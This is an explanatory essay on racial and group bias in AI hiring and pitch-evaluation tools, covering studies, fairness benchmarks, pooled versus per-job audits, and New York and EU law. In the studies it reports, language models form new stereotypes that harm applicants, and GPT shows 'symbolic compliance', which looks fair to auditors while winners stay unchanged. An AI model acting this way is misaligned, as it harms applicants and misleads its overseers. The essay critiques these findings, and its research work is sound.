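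Morla and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. Each decision was a single request to a model, the debate took place within one response, and no model used a tool or received the information its output requested. Three of the four models came from one company. The researchers had predicted that more elaborate procedures would increase disparities and that a model could treat groups equally in its words but not its actions, but neither pattern appeared as expected. They present the study as a way to measure bias, not as a general finding about agents. It is still unknown whether bias grows over a long series of real actions.

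Some bias could also arise only after deployment. In *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, Yildirim (2026) reports an experiment in which language models assigned people from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and learned whether each hire succeeded. Everyone was equally likely to succeed, but human players had formed stereotypes, for example by avoiding a group for medical jobs after one bad result, and the study found that models were even more prone to this. An employer that avoids a group gets no further evidence about it, so a stereotype based on an early bad result can persist. A test before deployment would miss this because the model has no stereotype about an invented group until it starts hiring.

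### Higher scores without more wins

A model can also improve on one measure of fairness without changing the outcome people care about. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Tristan Botelho and Qingyang Wang of Yale had GPT make 26,000 evaluations of identical start-up pitches under different founders' names. GPT was less likely to rank founders from underrepresented groups last, but no more likely to choose them as winners. According to a Taiwanese news report on the study (何, 2026, *AI評估表面公正實則不公平 研究揭露大型語言模型潛藏偏見*), GPT evaluated 2,000 pitches and gave slightly higher scores to those with the names of white women, Black men and Black women.

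Botelho and Wang call this symbolic compliance, meaning that a model avoids obvious discrimination without changing how it judges people. Suppose ten equally good pitches compete, and one founder's chance of coming last falls from 10% to 4% while their chance of winning stays at 10%. The founder's average rank improves, so an auditor who looked only at averages would think the founder had benefited. But an investor who funds only the winner would fund this founder no more often.

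This part of the experiment does not show that GPT treats these founders unfairly. The pitches were identical, so an unbiased evaluator would also give each founder the same chance of winning. The better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which GPT gave its own evaluation after seeing a simulated human's biased one. GPT corrected openly identity-based bias more readily than bias presented as ordinary business criticism, and its corrections were limited in both cases. But a business criticism may be sound, and GPT would need other evidence to tell whether bias motivated it. The results are a good reason not to rely on a model to correct for colleagues' prejudice, but they are weaker evidence that the model's own choices are prejudiced.

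### Weighting tests by the harm at stake

A biased film recommendation matters less than a biased medical decision. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, combined 12 datasets from nine areas of use into one score and gave more weight to areas where bias could do more harm. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1:

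$$\text{HALF} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d w_d s_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

Here $s_d$ is a model's fairness score on dataset $d$, from 0 to 1, and $w_d$ is the weight.

Models that did well in one area often did badly in another. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.77 on film recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. Some of this variation may come from how the researchers put different measures on a common scale, but it is still a good reason to test a model in the area where people will use it.

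The weights made little difference to the ranking of the eight models. Plain averages give the same order as the weighted scores, except that two pairs of adjacent models swap places. Mekky and colleagues report that weighting changes the ranking substantially, but their unweighted totals do not match the scores they publish. They give Claude 4 an unweighted total of 76.3, while the plain average of its 12 scores is about 61. A hospital would learn more from the medical results than from the weighted or unweighted total.

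### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from actual use. The researchers, from Stanford and two other universities, presented it at the FAccT conference in June. They obtained records from pymetrics, the company whose software had passed the company-funded audit that Young and colleagues criticised. That audit had inspected seven models. The new data covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto it.

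Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted anyone above 0.5 as recommended. On average, 58% of applicants for a position passed. The researchers treat the rest as effectively rejected, because a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications and recruiters could not read them all.

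Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic or Latino applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, so the software passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

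| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to such positions, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, wrongly gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to them. The summary also says that the tools "increase" racial bias, but the study doesn't compare the tools' results with what the employers would have done without them.

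More than 60% of applicants did not identify themselves as members of one of these four groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing answers hide further adverse impact, although the ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who answered differ from those who didn't. The researchers also applied an American legal standard to applicants from around the world. Adverse impact alone does not prove illegal discrimination, and they could not determine whether pymetrics had less discriminatory models available.

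### How a pooled audit hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse job | 180 of 300 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.92 |

The software fails the four-fifths rule for the finance job but passes comfortably when an auditor combines the results for both jobs, because the larger job dilutes the gap in the smaller one.

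Stanford HAI illustrates the problem with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Dilution is a more likely explanation for these data, because very few positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

Pooling can even hide a gap that exists in every job. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 30% for another. Of 200 white applicants, 50 apply for the first job and 150 for the second, so 100 succeed. Of 200 Black applicants, 150 apply for the first and 50 for the second, so 105 succeed. Black applicants appear to have a small advantage in the pooled figures, although their acceptance rate for each job is only three quarters of the white rate.

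Testing each job separately leaves fewer applicants in each test, so chance affects the results more. If everyone in two groups of 30 has a 50% chance of selection, the lower selection rate will be less than 80% of the higher one more than a third of the time. A significance test prevents most of these false alarms but will also miss some real gaps in jobs with few applicants. An auditor could report both the pooled and the separate results, with margins of error, and combine similar jobs at the same employer when a job has too few applicants to test alone.

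### Rejection by several employers

Employers that buy from the same vendor may reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that pymetrics used for positions at more than one company. Anyone who applied to two of those companies through the same model got the same score twice. Even different models used many of the same game results, because pymetrics kept them for 330 days.

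Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, this figure would be about 3%. A more widely quoted result is that the models rejected 4% of people who applied for ten positions from all ten. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. The four-position figure is much more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people. Most applicants (84%) applied for only one position through pymetrics, so repeated rejection by its models could not affect them during the period studied.

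The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Of the 939 people with usable results, none failed every model, and the least successful passed 52. But people don't apply for every job, and the researchers also simulated a more realistic range of applications. In that simulation, each applicant had to try 25 models for the share rejected by all of them to drop below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

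It is harder to show that the shared vendor caused the repeated rejections, because some applicants are better qualified than others and separate employers would also tend to reject the weaker ones. Suppose half of applicants have a 20% chance of rejection for any job and half have a 60% chance. If everyone had the average 40% chance, independent decisions would reject 2.6% of people four times in a row. With this mix of applicants, 6.6% would be rejected four times in a row even if every employer decided separately.

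Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections there were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. But the experiment deliberately made its applicants similarly attractive to employers, which removed much of the variation in quality found among real applicants. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality. The shared models and reused game results do show one way a vendor could make rejections more alike.

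Employers that buy screeners from different vendors may still reject the same applicants. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Liu & Wang on LLM Screeners* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which seven language-model screeners from four companies judged 800 artificial résumés and tended to reject the same ones. Such agreement could deny applicants with unusual careers a real second chance at another company, though it is not a fault if the rejected candidates are unsuitable.

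### What the laws require

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Employers must publish a summary of the audit. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it does not require evidence that the tool predicts who will do a job well.

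City guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor records from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues say the guidance's worked example appears to merge these records, and they want auditors to calculate ratios for each position instead. Software like the tool in the finance and warehouse example could pass an audit that pools the records. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool, and earlier research found that this weakened compliance.

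Even a careful group audit does not identify the people a tool has harmed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes changing each person's protected traits, and closely related facts, to those of the advantaged group and checking whether the decision changes. On the Adult dataset, the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest included 55% of the people it counted as harmed. However, the method used the same change to define harm and to find it, and Adult records incomes, not hiring decisions. The method is promising for choosing cases for human review, but it still needs testing on real applications.

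The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine training data for possible bias, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release. Employers that use the systems also have duties. The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or a ratio like four-fifths, so providers must choose what to measure and whether to pool data across jobs.

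These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems until December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check whether that change has taken effect.

### Whether a flawed audit is better than none

Defenders of audit laws can reply that even a pooled audit is useful, because it can expose a tool that disadvantages a group in most jobs and gives vendors a reason to collect the data that a better audit needs. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the same ratio job by job and found the gaps that the pooled figures had hidden. A city could require this calculation by amending its guidance, which would be much easier than creating an audit system from nothing.

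A pass may instead discourage further checks. An employer may take a vendor's good ratio as evidence about its own jobs, and a rejected applicant may have more trouble persuading a court or journalist to look closer. Pymetrics advertised its software as independently audited, but nobody has measured whether such claims make employers less careful. The defenders are probably right that scrapping audits would be a mistake, because the worst faults in current audits are easy to correct, but a pass based on pooled data still shouldn't be used as proof that a tool is fair.

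Testing the two views requires following applicants after the software has assessed them. Bommasani and colleagues do not know whom the employers interviewed or hired, or how well those people worked. Earlier studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether recruiters who see algorithmic recommendations make better or more discriminatory decisions. A useful record would link each applicant's group and recommendation to the interview decision, any job offer and later performance at work. It would also track rejected applicants across employers and include how long they took to find a job. To learn whether the tool had rejected good workers, employers would need to interview a random sample of the applicants it had not recommended and hire some of them. Like the hospital records that revealed the problem with the health-care algorithm, these data would provide evidence that did not come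 from the tool.

A regulator could then randomly assign willing employers to a pooled audit, a separate audit for each job or no new audit, and compare their hiring a year later. If the pooled audits reduced the gaps within jobs, a flawed audit would have been better than none. If they made no difference and employers also ran fewer checks of their own, critics would have good reason to call the pooled audits harmful.
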